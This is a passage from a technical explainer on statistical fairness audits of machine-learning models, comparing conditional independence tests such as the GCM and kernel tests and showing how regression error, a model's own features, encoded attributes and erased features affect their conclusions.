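2. Predict both vectors from the controls. The true average of the attribute's feature vector among people with controls z is its conditional mean embedding at z. With a universal kernel, it describes the whole distribution of the attribute at z and not just its mean.
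3. Subtract the predictions to get two residual vectors for each person, uᵢ for the attribute and vᵢ for the output.
4. For every pair of people i and j, multiply three similarities: hᵢⱼ = k_Z(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) × ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩ × ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩.
5. Average hᵢⱼ over all pairs. A large positive average is evidence against conditional independence.
6. Compare this average with the values that chance alone would produce.

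The second step usually uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts a person's feature vector as a weighted sum of the training vectors. The weights depend on how similar the person's controls are to those in the training data, and a penalty keeps the predictions smooth.

With linear kernels for attribute and output, hᵢⱼ is k_Z(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) × Rᵢ × Rⱼ, where R is the residual product from the GCM. The two candidates in the earlier GCM example had identical controls, so their similarity k_Z is 1. Their residual products were 0.03 and 0.035, so hᵢⱼ for the pair is 0.00105. If one product had been negative, the pair would have lowered the average. Two people with very different controls contribute almost nothing.

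For the last step, the auditor needs the distribution of the average under the null hypothesis. The average then follows a weighted sum of chi-squared variables whose weights depend on the data, so no standard threshold like 1.96 applies. Pogodin and colleagues simulate the distribution with the wild bootstrap. The auditor gives each person a random sign, +1 or −1, multiplies every hᵢⱼ by the signs of both people, and recomputes the average. Repeating this many times shows how large the average becomes when nothing makes the pairs agree systematically. The p-value is the share of simulated averages that exceed the real one.

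### When zero means conditional independence

If the predictions are perfect, the average over pairs estimates

KCI = E[k_Z(Z, Z′) × ⟨C(Z), C(Z′)⟩],

where Z and Z′ are the controls of two people drawn at random. C(z) collects the covariances, among people with controls z, between the functions of the attribute and the functions of the output.

He and colleagues restate this in a form that is easier to interpret. KCI is zero exactly when the average of

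w(Z) × Cov(f(A), g(Ŷ) | Z)

is zero for every function f, g and w in the families of the three kernels. If all three kernels are universal, KCI is zero if and only if Ŷ ⊥ A | Z. With a poorer kernel, a value of zero rules out only the dependence that its family can express.

A linear kernel is enough for a variable with two values, because a straight line can pass through any two points. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, C(z) is therefore the single number e(z)(1 − e(z)) × gap(z) from the previous section. Only the kernel on the controls can then add to what the GCM detects.

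The GCM is nearly a special case of KCI. With linear kernels for the attribute and output and a constant kernel for the controls, KCI is the square of the quantity the GCM estimates. The weighted GCM corresponds to the control kernel k_Z(z, z′) = w(z) × w(z′). Unlike KCI, the GCM keeps the sign of the covariance and divides by a standard error. When the attribute has several categories, the GCM takes the largest entry, while KCI sums the squared entries.

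The kernel on the controls can keep opposite gaps from cancelling, as the two strata with gaps of +10 and −10 points show. Their conditional covariances are +0.025 and −0.025. With a constant kernel, pairs from the same stratum contribute +0.000625 on average and pairs from different strata contribute −0.000625. Both kinds of pair are equally common, so the contributions cancel and KCI is zero. The auditor can instead use a kernel equal to 1 within a stratum and 0 across strata, without knowing which stratum favours which group. Only the positive contributions then remain, and KCI is about 0.0003.

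### The kernel on the controls decides the power

With continuous controls, the auditor has to choose how similar two people must be to count as a pair. In their sine-wave simulation, He and colleagues study this choice with a standard normal control Z and a correlation of sin(βZ) between the residuals, so a larger β makes the wave faster. They derive a formula for KCI, which gives the following values when the residuals have variance 1.

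| Lengthscale of the kernel on Z | KCI, slow wave (β = 1) | KCI, fast wave (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.034 |
| 0.3 | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.00001 |
| Infinite (as in the GCM) | 0 | 0 |

A long lengthscale mixes regions where the correlation is positive with regions where it is negative, while a short one gives weight to very few pairs of samples. The best value in between depends on how quickly the dependence changes, which the auditor does not know.

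Earlier kernel tests, including Pogodin and colleagues', took the kernel on the controls from one of the regressions. But a kernel that predicts well can still miss dependence. In a hiring audit, scores might rise steadily with years of experience, so a kernel with a long lengthscale would predict them well. If the gap between men's and women's scores changes direction every few years, though, detecting it needs a short lengthscale. In He and colleagues' simulation with the fast wave, the GCM failed to detect the dependence, and KCI with a standard kernel often missed it.

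He and colleagues instead choose the kernel that maximises the ratio of the estimated KCI to its standard deviation, which is a good approximation to power in large samples. They choose the kernel on training data and run the test on separate data. With this choice, KCI rarely missed the fast wave.

### How regression errors become false alarms

He and colleagues prove that if the auditor knew the true conditional mean embeddings, a simple threshold would limit false alarms at every sample size, and with universal kernels the test would detect any dependence given enough data. So the impossibility theorem applies to kernel tests only because the auditor has to estimate the embeddings.

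Let Δ_A(z) and Δ_Y(z) be the errors in the two predictions at controls z. Under the null hypothesis, with linear kernels for a single attribute and a single output, the statistic does not centre on zero but on

E[k_Z(Z, Z′) × Δ_A(Z) × Δ_A(Z′) × Δ_Y(Z) × Δ_Y(Z′)].

Regression errors usually change gradually with the controls, so a regression that predicts too high a value for one person probably does the same for someone with similar controls. For such a pair, Δ_A(Z) × Δ_A(Z′) and Δ_Y(Z) × Δ_Y(Z′) are both positive, and so is their product. The wild bootstrap does not correct for this, because its random signs remove the systematic agreement between errors from the simulated averages but not from the real one.

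KCI can raise a false alarm where the GCM does not. If the product of the two errors is positive in some regions and negative in others, it can cancel in the GCM's average. A kernel with a short lengthscale prevents this cancellation, just as it keeps real gaps from cancelling.

Choosing the kernel to maximize power can make false alarms more common. He et al. ran 500 simulations, each testing 200 people at a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. When they trained the regressions on another 200 people, the false alarm rate depended on the kernel's lengthscale and rose sharply over part of the range. With 1,000 training observations, it stayed under control at every lengthscale. With the small training set, maximizing power tends to select a lengthscale where false alarms are common, because the regression errors look like a strong signal there. Ordinary independence tests can search for the best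 kernel without this risk, since they set the threshold by shuffling the data.

He and colleagues also simulated two scenarios with three controls, using 200 training and 200 test observations and a kernel chosen for power.

| | False alarms (nominal 5%) | Missed dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute, output and their dependence all vary with the same control | 21% | 0% |
| Each varies with a different control | 10% | 8% |

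Both regressions tend to make errors in the same places when the attribute and output depend on the same control, while their errors are less closely related when the controls differ. Each rate comes from 100 simulated datasets, so the 10% has a standard error of about 3 points, but 21% is clearly too high. Audits are likely to resemble the shared-control scenario, because auditors control for a factor when they suspect that both the score and the group shares vary with it.

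In the scenario with a shared control, choosing the kernel for power slightly reduced false alarms, probably because the chosen kernel ignored the two irrelevant controls. In the scenario with separate controls, it increased false alarms when the regressions were poorly trained.

An experiment with photographs of faces shows how a test's conclusion can depend on the quality of its regression. Yi Zhang and colleagues tested whether a person's age depends on the full photograph, given the same photograph with one region masked. Their p-values stayed above 5%, which suggested that the masked region was not critical for estimating age. He and colleagues later repeated the test with the same network, but trained it from scratch instead of pretraining it on a large image collection. The network predicted age less accurately, and the p-values fell for every region. An auditor with only the second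 network could have concluded that each region carries information about age that the rest of the face does not.

### Why a larger test set can make matters worse

More test data can make false alarms more likely in KCI. The threshold for rejecting independence shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n test observations, but the bias from regression errors depends on the training data and does not shrink as test data is added.

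Suppose the threshold is 0.0020 with 200 test observations, and regression errors add 0.0005 to the statistic. This bias raises the false alarm rate somewhat. With 2,000 test observations, the threshold falls to about 0.0002, well below the bias, so most tests will reject a true null hypothesis. He et al. show that the bias has to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of test observations, for the threshold to remain correct.

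Kernel ridge regression needs a lot of training data to predict accurately. According to Pogodin and colleagues, with a universal kernel on the variable being predicted, its error shrinks at best in proportion to the inverse fourth root of the training sample size, so halving the error takes at least sixteen times as much data. Their guarantee for the wild bootstrap requires the training sample to grow faster than the square of the test sample, even under favourable assumptions. An auditor who doubles the test set should therefore more than quadruple the training set. Using separate training and test sets does not remove the bias, because both predictions can still be wrong at the same values of the latent features.

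### SplitKCI

Pogodin and colleagues reduce the bias with SplitKCI, which trains two regressions for the attribute on separate halves of the training data and uses one for each person in a pair. In ordinary KCI, both people's attribute residuals contain errors from the same regression. With two regressions, the random parts of the errors are unrelated and average out. The error caused by the smoothing penalty remains, and grows slightly because each regression has only half the data, but the largest term in the theoretical bound on the bias disappears.

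They also prove that only one of the two conditional mean embeddings has to be right for the statistic to be zero if and only if conditional independence holds. The auditor can therefore concentrate on predicting the model's output well and use a simpler kernel, which needs less data, for the attribute. Extra records that contain only the controls and the output improve that prediction. An auditor who can run the model can generate more of these records, which don't need to include anyone's sex or race.

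In simulations, SplitKCI had fewer false alarms than KCI, but its false alarm rate did not always fall to the nominal 5%. In one simulation, the attribute depended on the square of a noise term in the output, so the residuals were dependent but uncorrelated. The GCM almost never detected this dependence, while both kernel tests usually did. In another, with 40 controls, the kernel tests still raised too many false alarms but did much better than the GCM and a corrected version of the RBPT.

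Pogodin and colleagues also repeated Maia Polo and colleagues' check on shuffled car insurance prices, and the false alarm rates of KCI and SplitKCI both stayed close to 5%. That audit controls for only one variable, so the regressions are much easier than they would be with a neural representation. SplitKCI is far from a complete solution, according to He and colleagues, who include several of its developers.

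### The generalised kernel covariance measure

Another option is to replace kernel ridge regression. Its computing time grows with the cube of the sample size, and the auditor must choose a lengthscale for every control and a penalty strength to tune it fully. Many implementations use rules of thumb instead, which can lead to poor predictions.

The generalised kernel covariance measure (GKCM) keeps the feature vectors for attribute and output but allows any regression method that can predict them. Bergen and colleagues, who proposed it, recommend random forests, which split people into groups with similar controls and average the feature vectors within each group. The GKCM controls false alarms uniformly under much the same conditions on the regressions as the GCM. Fernández and Rivera had already developed kernel versions of the GCM and the weighted GCM in *A general framework for the analysis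 of kernel-based tests* (2022).

GKCM omits the kernel on the controls because Bergen and colleagues expect it would raise more false alarms. GKCM therefore averages each conditional covariance over all the controls, as the GCM does. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, it amounts to the GCM with a different way of calculating the p-value, so it cannot detect the opposite gaps in the two strata.

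GKCM's advantage appears when the output is a score. In one of Bergen and colleagues' simulations, the variable standing in for the attribute changed only the spread of the outcome. In another, its effect was curved and reversed direction depending on the value of one of the controls. In both, GKCM with random forests had at least as much power as every other test. When the effect was small and linear, it had less power than average.

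### Tests that learn their features

A Gaussian kernel treats every control alike unless the auditor gives each its own lengthscale, and with hundreds of controls almost no two people are similar. *Toward Scalable and Valid Conditional Independence Testing with Spectral Representations* (Fröhlich, Kostić and colleagues, 2026) instead uses neural networks to learn a small number of functions. One network learns functions of the attribute, another learns functions of the output and controls together, and a third learns functions of the controls alone. Training searches for the functions that reveal the most conditional dependence. On separate data, the test computes the covariance between the attribute functions and the output functions, subtracts the part that the control functions account for, and adds up the squares of what is left.

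In simulations with 1,000 observations and 50 to 300 control variables, this test kept false alarms under control and still had power. KCI raised too many false alarms, and the GCM avoided that problem but had very little power.

The theoretical guarantee is less reassuring because, apart from a mild technical condition, it requires only that the learned functions have a variance close to 1 and be nearly uncorrelated within each set. Functions of the controls can meet this requirement and still be irrelevant to both the attribute and the output. The subtraction then removes nothing, and the statistic still includes all the dependence due to the controls. The test is valid only if the third network learns functions of the controls that are related to both the attribute and the output, which again depends on learning well from limited data.

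Fröhlich and colleagues also applied the test to breast cancer. They asked whether three gene-activity scores carry information about survival after controlling for 384 features that a neural network computed from tissue images. Their test gave a p-value below 0.001, while KCI gave 0.068. But the 1,341 observations are image patches from only 135 slides, and patches from the same slide share the same survival outcome. The tests assume independent observations, so the evidence is weaker than the small p-value suggests.

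### Correcting the threshold and testing as data arrive

An auditor can adjust the test's threshold instead of improving the regressions. *Empirically Calibrated Conditional Independence Tests* (2026) does this by calibrating a test's false alarm rate. In a simulation with 200 observations and ten controls, the adjustment brought false alarms much closer to the nominal rate but reduced power.

Auditors of a deployed model may also want to test repeatedly as new decisions come in. Running an ordinary test every week and stopping at the first significant result would raise the false alarm rate even with perfect regressions. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) turns KCI into a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money, bets part of it on each new batch of data, and rejects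 the null hypothesis if the total ever reaches 20 (1/α for α = 0.05). If the null hypothesis is true and the bets are fair, the probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

Regression errors make the bets slightly unfair. He and Sutherland's bound on the false alarm rate grows with the product of the two regression errors, summed over all batches, so a long audit needs regressions that keep improving. On shuffled car insurance data, their test raised few false alarms in all four states, while two of the three competing sequential tests rejected the true null hypothesis almost every time.

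### Choosing between a kernel test and the GCM

For yes-or-no decisions about two groups, a kernel test adds only the ability to detect gaps between the groups that change direction across the controls. The weighted GCM can also detect these gaps, using regressions that predict single numbers. There is more reason to use a kernel test when the output is a score and a difference in its spread would matter, or when the output is a text or an image that no single number describes well.

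A significant KCI result is harder to use than a significant GCM result. It does not show which group the model favours, and the size of the statistic depends on the kernels, so the auditor cannot convert it into a gap in percentage points. After a significant result, the auditor still has to estimate the gap separately for different ranges of the control variables.

If KCI rejects and the GCM does not, the cause may be a real dependence that cancels on average or an error that the two regressions share. To investigate, the auditor can retrain the regressions on more data while keeping the test set the same. The effect of regression errors should shrink as the predictions improve, while a real dependence should remain. This requires much more training data than test data. In He and colleagues' simplest simulation, which had one control, five training observations per test observation were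 enough.

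## What can be learned when the controls are a neural network's own features?

The GCM and the kernel tests both rely on variation in the output that the controls cannot predict. No such variation exists if the controls are the features from which the audited network computes its output. The features may also reveal the attribute so precisely that people with the same features all belong to one group, so there is no one from another group to compare them with.

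### Why a model's own layer always passes

Suppose a network computes its output from a layer Z by a fixed formula, Ŷ = f(Z). Then for every group a,

P(Ŷ = f(z) | Z = z, A = a) = 1.

The group makes no difference to this probability, so Ŷ ⊥ A | Z.

The proof does not depend on the training data or the content of the layer, so it holds however biased the model is. For example, a hiring network's last layer might have just two numbers, an estimate of skill and an indicator that equals 1 for men and 0 for women. If the score is the skill estimate plus 0.2 times the indicator, men score 0.2 higher than women with the same skill estimate. Yet controlling for the layer hides this gap, because any two people with the same two numbers have the same sex and get the same score. The result also holds for a model that picks its answer at random, as language models usually do, if it computes the probabilities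 from Z alone and the random draw is unrelated to the attribute.

*Factored space models* (2024) uses the example of a list of numbers and their average. The list determines the average, so once the list is known, no other variable adds information about the average. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes how such relationships produce errors in algorithms that infer causes from conditional independence tests. If X determines Y, and Y affects a third variable, then Y and the third variable are independent given X, so the algorithm deletes the real causal link between them.

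Askari and Golnari's diagnostic models have this structure. The researchers passed chest X-rays through pretrained encoders, which turn each image into a representation of 512 or 768 numbers, and trained small classifiers on those numbers. Each classifier's output is therefore independent of age, sex and race given the representation, so a test that controlled for the representation could not have revealed the age gaps in missed diagnoses mentioned earlier.

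### When something bypasses the layer

The test can be informative only if the output depends on both the layer's features, Z, and something that doesn't pass through the layer, S, so that Ŷ = f(Z, S). It then checks whether S is related to the attribute among people with the same Z.

The simplest case is a model that adds the attribute after the layer, for example by combining an image's representation with the patient's recorded sex before the final calculation. Another is a cut-off that differs between groups. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 0.60 in group 1 and at least 0.65 in group 0. Two applicants with identical features and a score of 0.62 then get different decisions if they are in different groups. If 10% of applicants score between the cut-offs, and both groups are equally common at every value of the features, the GCM's target is 0.10 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.025.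 With perfect regressions, the residual products have a standard deviation of 0.075, so even 100 applicants would give a T of about 3.3.

People can also change the output. A recruiter who reverses some of a model's recommendations may be responding to the candidate's sex, or to something correlated with sex that came up in the interview and that the model never received. Rejecting conditional independence shows that the final decisions differ between groups among candidates with the same features, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

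Sometimes the bypass is inside the network. Many networks have skip connections, which carry information past a layer, so later layers receive more than that layer's output. Language models compute a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and later layers combine vectors from different positions. An auditor who saves only the last token's vector from a middle layer misses information that later layers take from other positions, such as a first name at the top of a CV. In the final layer of a standard language model, though, the last token's vector determines the probabilities of the next token, so the proof applies again.

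An auditor with access to the network can check whether anything bypasses the layer by feeding the stored features Z through the rest of the network, f, and comparing the results with the recorded outputs Ŷ. If they match for everyone, nothing has bypassed the layer, so conditional independence holds and no statistical test is needed. If they do not match, the auditor can test the difference Ŷ − f(Z) instead of Ŷ. Both tests have the same null hypothesis, since f(Z) is constant once Z is fixed, but using the difference means the regression no longer has to estimate f.

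Auditors may compress the layer's 768 features into a few dozen summary numbers to make the regressions easier, but this also changes what the test measures. The summary no longer determines the output, so the test can reject, but the rejection may be due to any information the compression discarded.

### Why the GCM can still reject

Although conditional independence is certain when Ŷ = f(Z), the GCM can report the opposite. It normally relies on the output's residual being mostly noise. Here the residual is f(Z) − m̂(Z), which is purely the error of the regression. Call this error δ_Y(Z), let δ_A(Z) be the error in the predicted attribute, and let ε be the part of the attribute that the controls cannot predict. The product of the residuals is then

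R = (ε + δ_A(Z)) × δ_Y(Z) = ε × δ_Y(Z) + δ_A(Z) × δ_Y(Z).

The first term has mean zero if the auditor trained the output regression on separate data, and the second is the bias. In an ordinary audit, better predictions of the output shrink the bias, while noise in the output keeps the standard deviation of R roughly constant, so the bias in T shrinks too. Here δ_Y multiplies both terms, so if every error in the output regression shrinks by a factor of ten, the mean and standard deviation of R do too, and T stays the same.

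Suppose an audit covers 2,000 people, ε has a variance of 0.20, and the attribute predictions are off by 0.03, too high in some regions of the feature space and too low in others. If the output errors change sign in the same places, T centres on

√2000 × 0.03 / √0.20 ≈ 3.0,

whether the output errors are 0.03 or 0.00003. A nominal 5% test then raises a false alarm about 85% of the time. In the earlier example of 2,000 people, where the output had its own noise, errors of 0.03 in both predictions shifted T by only 0.2.

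Without noise in the output, the test loses the protection of multiplying two small errors, so a good output regression no longer compensates for a poor attribute regression. Unless the two errors happen to be unrelated, the attribute regression's mean squared error has to shrink faster than 1/n by itself. Even an estimate of a single average from n observations has a mean squared error proportional to 1/n.

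KCI has the same weakness. Scaling the output residuals by any factor scales the statistic and all its bootstrap values equally, so the p-value does not change as the residuals shrink toward zero. In the extreme case, where the output is a linear function of the layer and the auditor uses linear regression, the regression predicts the output perfectly. Only the computer's rounding errors remain, and T can take almost any value. An auditor should therefore check how much of the output's variance is left after the regression before interpreting any result, because T is meaningless if almost none is left.

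### When the features reveal the attribute

The opening proof also works with output and attribute swapped. If the features Z determine the attribute A, then Ŷ ⊥ A | Z holds for every possible output Ŷ, even one that a manager assigned by looking only at the applicant's sex. Each value of the features then occurs in only one group, so overlap fails completely.

Researchers test how much a representation reveals about a protected attribute by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the features. Askari and Golnari trained linear probes on the representations of 15,000 patients. The probes for RAD-DINO, an encoder specialised in X-rays, reached an AUROC of 1.00 for sex, 0.90 for age group and 0.78 for self-reported race. RAD-DINO's training data included images from the same dataset, so Askari and Golnari treat its results as an upper bound for encoders of this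 kind.

Brain scans give less uniform results. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested five encoders on two datasets and found that a random forest could predict sex from the representations with a balanced accuracy between 0.68 and 0.95. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for women and men, so guessing gives 0.5. None of the encoders had been trained to recognise sex.

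A weak probe can miss a protected attribute that a stronger one detects. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) uses linear probes for CT scans because they are simple and unlikely to overfit. But *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), which examined encoders that learn from images and text together, found that detecting race depended on the probe. Classifiers that compare each patient with the most similar ones did little better than chance for almost all the models, and linear probes failed for some, but a small neural network still recovered race. Every type of probe detected sex and age. An auditor who relies on a linear probe may therefore overestimate how much the groups' features overlap.

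The AUROC gives a rough idea of how much power the test loses when the features encode the protected attribute. The next table assumes two equally large groups whose probe scores follow bell curves of equal width, and a gap that is the same for everyone. The middle column is the average of e(1 − e), the GCM's weight, and the last column is calculated from it.

| AUROC for the attribute | Average of e(1 − e) | People needed, compared with no encoding |
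|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.78 | 0.19 | 1.3 times |
| 0.90 | 0.13 | 2 times |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 7 times |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 23 times |

By this measure, testing for an effect of race, with an AUROC of 0.78, requires few extra patients, but testing for an effect of sex, with an AUROC that rounds to 1.00, would require at least ten times as many patients. The result for sex would also depend on the few women whose X-rays look like men's and the few men whose X-rays look like women's. An auditor can restrict the test to people whose predicted probability is between, say, 5% and 95%, but the conclusion then applies only to them.

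The problem of tiny residuals also arises for the attribute when the layer encodes it strongly. If the layer determines the output as well, both residuals contain only regression error. T then grows with the square root of the sample size unless the products of the errors average zero.

### Features from a separate pretrained network

An auditor can control for features from a different network, such as one that another team trained on other chest X-rays, instead of the model's own layer. Those features don't determine the model's output exactly, and whether they are good controls depends on what information they retain from the image.

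Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, study this question for medical treatments. A scan may show how severe a fracture is, and severity influences both the choice of treatment and the patient's recovery. To estimate the treatment's effect, the analyst has to compare patients with similar scans. They adopt three conditions, each stronger than the last, under which features Z can replace the full image X. With the attribute in place of the treatment and the model's output in place of recovery, the conditions are:

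- Valid adjustment: for each group, averaging the expected output over everyone gives the same result with Z as with X.
- Mean sufficiency: for each group, the expected output given Z equals the expected output given X for practically every image, and not just on average.
- Distribution sufficiency: Ŷ ⊥ X | A, Z, so once the group and the features are known, the rest of the image adds nothing about the output.

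Valid adjustment is enough to estimate an average effect that weights everyone equally, but not enough for the GCM, which weights people by e(1 − e), or for KCI, which tests for differences at each value of the features. Under mean sufficiency, the gap between groups in average output is the same whether the auditor holds the features or the image fixed. Distribution sufficiency extends this to the output's whole distribution.

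These conditions suit outputs that depend on more than the image, such as a doctor's decision or the score of a model that also reads the patient's record. They are less helpful for a model that reads only the image. The image determines such a model's output, so holding the complete image fixed would leave nothing to test. The auditor needs features that keep the relevant factor, such as severity, and omit the rest, and pretraining on a general task doesn't guarantee this. A rejection then means that the audited model responds to something in the image that is linked to the attribute and missing from the outside features. That could be breast tissue, or it could be a sign of disease that the outside network ignored. (Features that record severity with error leave a gap of their own, which the next section examines.)

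### Why rotation matters

Even suitable features can be hard to use in a regression, because a network's individual features have no fixed meaning. Schulte and colleagues point out that rotating all the features and reversing the rotation in the next layer's weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Both versions fit the training data equally well, so training doesn't select between them.

Suppose disease severity equals the first of two features, z₁. After a 45-degree rotation, the features are u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, and severity equals (u + v)/√2. A relationship that involved one feature now involves both. With 768 features, a typical rotation spreads it over all of them. The rotation also removes additivity, the assumption that each feature contributes separately. If the output depends on z₁², that term becomes (u² + 2uv + v²)/2, and uv depends on both features. Schulte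 and colleagues prove that almost every invertible linear transformation destroys sparsity and additivity.

This affects the choice of regression. The lasso assumes that only a few features matter, and random forests split the data on one feature at a time. Both are popular for tabular data, but there is no good reason to expect either to work on a neural network's representation.

Rotation does not change smoothness or intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data really vary. Points on a curled sheet of paper have three coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of two. Schulte and colleagues estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 12 for one network's representations of chest X-rays, which have 1,024 features.

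The GCM requires the regression function to have roughly half as many derivatives as there are controls. For these features that would mean 512 derivatives, but only about 6 if the regression can exploit their intrinsic dimension of 12. Since 6 is still a lot, the researchers also assume that the function consists of simple steps, each combining a few quantities. Each step must then have more than about half as many derivatives as inputs. They prove that neural networks can exploit both the low intrinsic dimension and the division into simple steps.

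Their experiments used film reviews, which a language model turned into 768 features each, and 5,863 chest X-rays of children. They simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on the review's sentiment or on whether the child had pneumonia, so the true effect was known. Their method, double machine learning, combines an outcome regression and a treatment regression so that the estimate's error depends on the product of the two regressions' errors, much as in the GCM. The estimates were clearly biased with the lasso or random forests but unbiased with ordinary linear regression. With more complex confounding, only a neural network, among the options tested, gave valid confidence intervals.

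In another comparison, which used 500 X-rays, pretrained features gave unbiased estimates, but networks trained from scratch on those X-rays did not. This supports using pretrained features when an auditor has few images. However, linear regression is safe only with many more people than features, as the minimum-norm fit in Maia Polo and colleagues' simulation showed. The pneumonia experiment was also a favourable case because the encoder's developers had trained it on chest X-rays. An auditor may care about a factor that is much less visible in the features.

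### Testing an image and holding an image fixed

Some studies also apply conditional independence tests to images but avoid most of these problems. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (Simnacher, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether brain scans are related to behavioural traits after controlling for a set of named confounders. The method turns each scan into features, then applies an existing test to the features and the trait. On data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, the tests confirmed several earlier findings of no link between brain structure and personality.

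In this design the image is one of the two variables under test, and the controls are ordinary recorded variables. If the image is independent of a trait given the controls, every summary of the image is too. A poor encoder can therefore hide a dependence, which reduces power, but it cannot create one as long as the researchers trained it on suitable separate data. When the image is the control, a poor encoder can make a model that treats similar people alike appear to depend on the attribute, because people with the same features still differ in the image.

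The design of Simnacher and colleagues suits audits of models that generate images. For instance, an auditor could test whether generated portraits differ by the user's sex when the occupation in the request is the same.

A related test can check whether features are good enough to serve as controls. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Robust Conditional Independence Testing with Generative Neural Networks*, applied it to images of handwritten digits. They compressed each image to a few features and tested whether the full image added information about the digit beyond those features. With an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them, the median p-value rose above 5% at seven features. Principal component analysis, a linear method, needed more than 15 features to pass that threshold. With average pooling, which lowers the image's resolution, the median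 p-value was still below 5% for a 5 × 5 grid.

An auditor could run the same check with a measure of severity in place of the digit, if that measure is available for at least some patients. But a high p-value would not prove the features are sufficient. Zhang and colleagues computed each p-value from 250 test images, and a test on more images might have detected information that seven features lose.

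### Features that hide the attribute

Since encoding reduces overlap, an auditor may want to remove the attribute from the features before using them as controls. This restores overlap but can defeat the purpose of controlling. The average conditional covariance satisfies

E[Cov(A, Ŷ | Z)] = Cov(A, Ŷ) − Cov(E[A | Z], E[Ŷ | Z]).

If the cleaned features are independent of the attribute, E[A | Z] is the same for everyone and the last term is zero. The GCM's target then equals the overall covariance between attribute and output, as if the auditor had used no controls. On the original hiring table, it would reflect the full 20-point gap, although equally skilled candidates have equal chances.

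The reason is that skill differs between the groups, so features that contain no information about the group cannot represent skill accurately. More generally, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if a label and an attribute are associated, features that carry information about the label cannot be independent of the attribute both overall and within each value of the label. In the hiring table, suppose a feature equals 1 for skilled candidates and 0 for the rest. Its average is 0.8 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0. To equalise the averages while keeping the distance between skilled and unskilled candidates, an eraser has to lower the feature by 0.4 in group 1 relative to group 0 at each skill level. An auditor who holds the cleaned feature fixed therefore no longer compares equally skilled people.

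Their experiments also show that erasure can be incomplete. LEACE, the most common method, changes the features as little as possible while giving both groups the same average features, so a linear probe on the data used for fitting scores exactly 0.5. The researchers applied it to 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, with collapsed lung as the label and chest tube as the attribute to erase. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a stronger probe that was also given the diagnosis still detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. Erasure also removed medical information, lowering a linear probe's score for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. On photographs of faces, the stronger probe's AUROC after erasure, averaged over 85 pairs of attributes, was between 0.860 and 0.900 for four encoders.

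Another approach removes the attribute only within each value of the label. He, Li and colleagues equalise the groups' average features separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. The linear probe for the diagnosis then reached 0.865, but the stronger probe still detected the tube at 0.767. Linear removal leaves nonlinear information about the attribute, which a flexible regression in the GCM or KCI can use to predict it.

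In *Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation*, Hwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) train the encoder to produce features that are independent of the attribute given the label. In a test with artificial images, one pair of bright spots was legitimate evidence for the label and another pair was the protected attribute. A classifier could reach 0.83 accuracy using only the legitimate pair and 0.94 using both. Their method reached 0.84 and cut the measured dependence between features and attribute from 0.432 to 0.055, where zero means no dependence. Enforcing independence only on the final output left the dependence at 0.298, so a model's output can look much fairer than its internal features.

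Such features are more useful as controls because they can keep the information needed to predict the label, while the remaining overlap depends only on how strongly the label and attribute are associated. If the features also identify the label exactly, conditional independence given them implies equalised odds, but if they identify it only roughly, the groups may still differ in the label at the same feature values. The auditor also needs to run a nonlinear probe within each label to check the claimed independence. None of this helps if the audited model computes its output from the cleaned features, because the proof at the start applies to them as well.

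### Comparing the choices

Unlike a network's own features, named variables have a fixed meaning. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, describe each skin lesion with ten measurements, including its asymmetry, border irregularity and colours. They also trained a neural network on photographs of the lesions, and it was more accurate for men than for women. An auditor could test whether the network's score still depends on sex with the ten measurements held fixed, and a dermatologist could judge whether those are the right measurements to use.

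Choosing the variables is harder. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, work with "admissible" attributes, which are allowed to influence a decision even if the protected attribute affects them. They describe two common difficulties. Experts may disagree about whether an attribute is admissible, as with a postcode, which correlates with race but may also show that a large local employer is about to close. And some relevant factors, such as a student's resilience, are missing from the records.

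With any of these controls, regression error can cause a false rejection. The table shows what a rejection means if the auditor has ruled this out.

| Controls | Main difficulty | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|
| The audited model's own layer | The layer may determine the output, which leaves nothing to test | Something that bypasses the layer differs between groups; if nothing bypasses it, the rejection must be an error |
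| Features from an outside encoder | They may miss a relevant factor or encode the attribute | The output depends on something linked to the attribute that the outside features miss, whether legitimate or not |
| Features cleaned of the attribute overall | They cannot fully record a factor that differs between groups | The output differs between groups, but people who are alike in the relevant factor may still be treated alike |
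| Features cleaned of the attribute within each label | Nonlinear traces may remain, and the features may identify the label only roughly | Groups differ in output at the same feature values, because of the attribute or a remaining difference in the label or another factor |
| Named variables | The list may be incomplete or include variables that do not justify a difference | People who match on the listed variables get different outputs depending on their group, possibly because of an unlisted factor |

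## What happens when the features only approximate the factor to be held fixed?

Even with perfect regressions and good overlap, a conditional independence test compares people who have the same values of the controls but may differ in the latent factor those controls approximate. If the protected groups also differ in that factor, a model that treats equally skilled or equally ill people alike can appear to depend on the protected attribute.

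### A noisy record of skill

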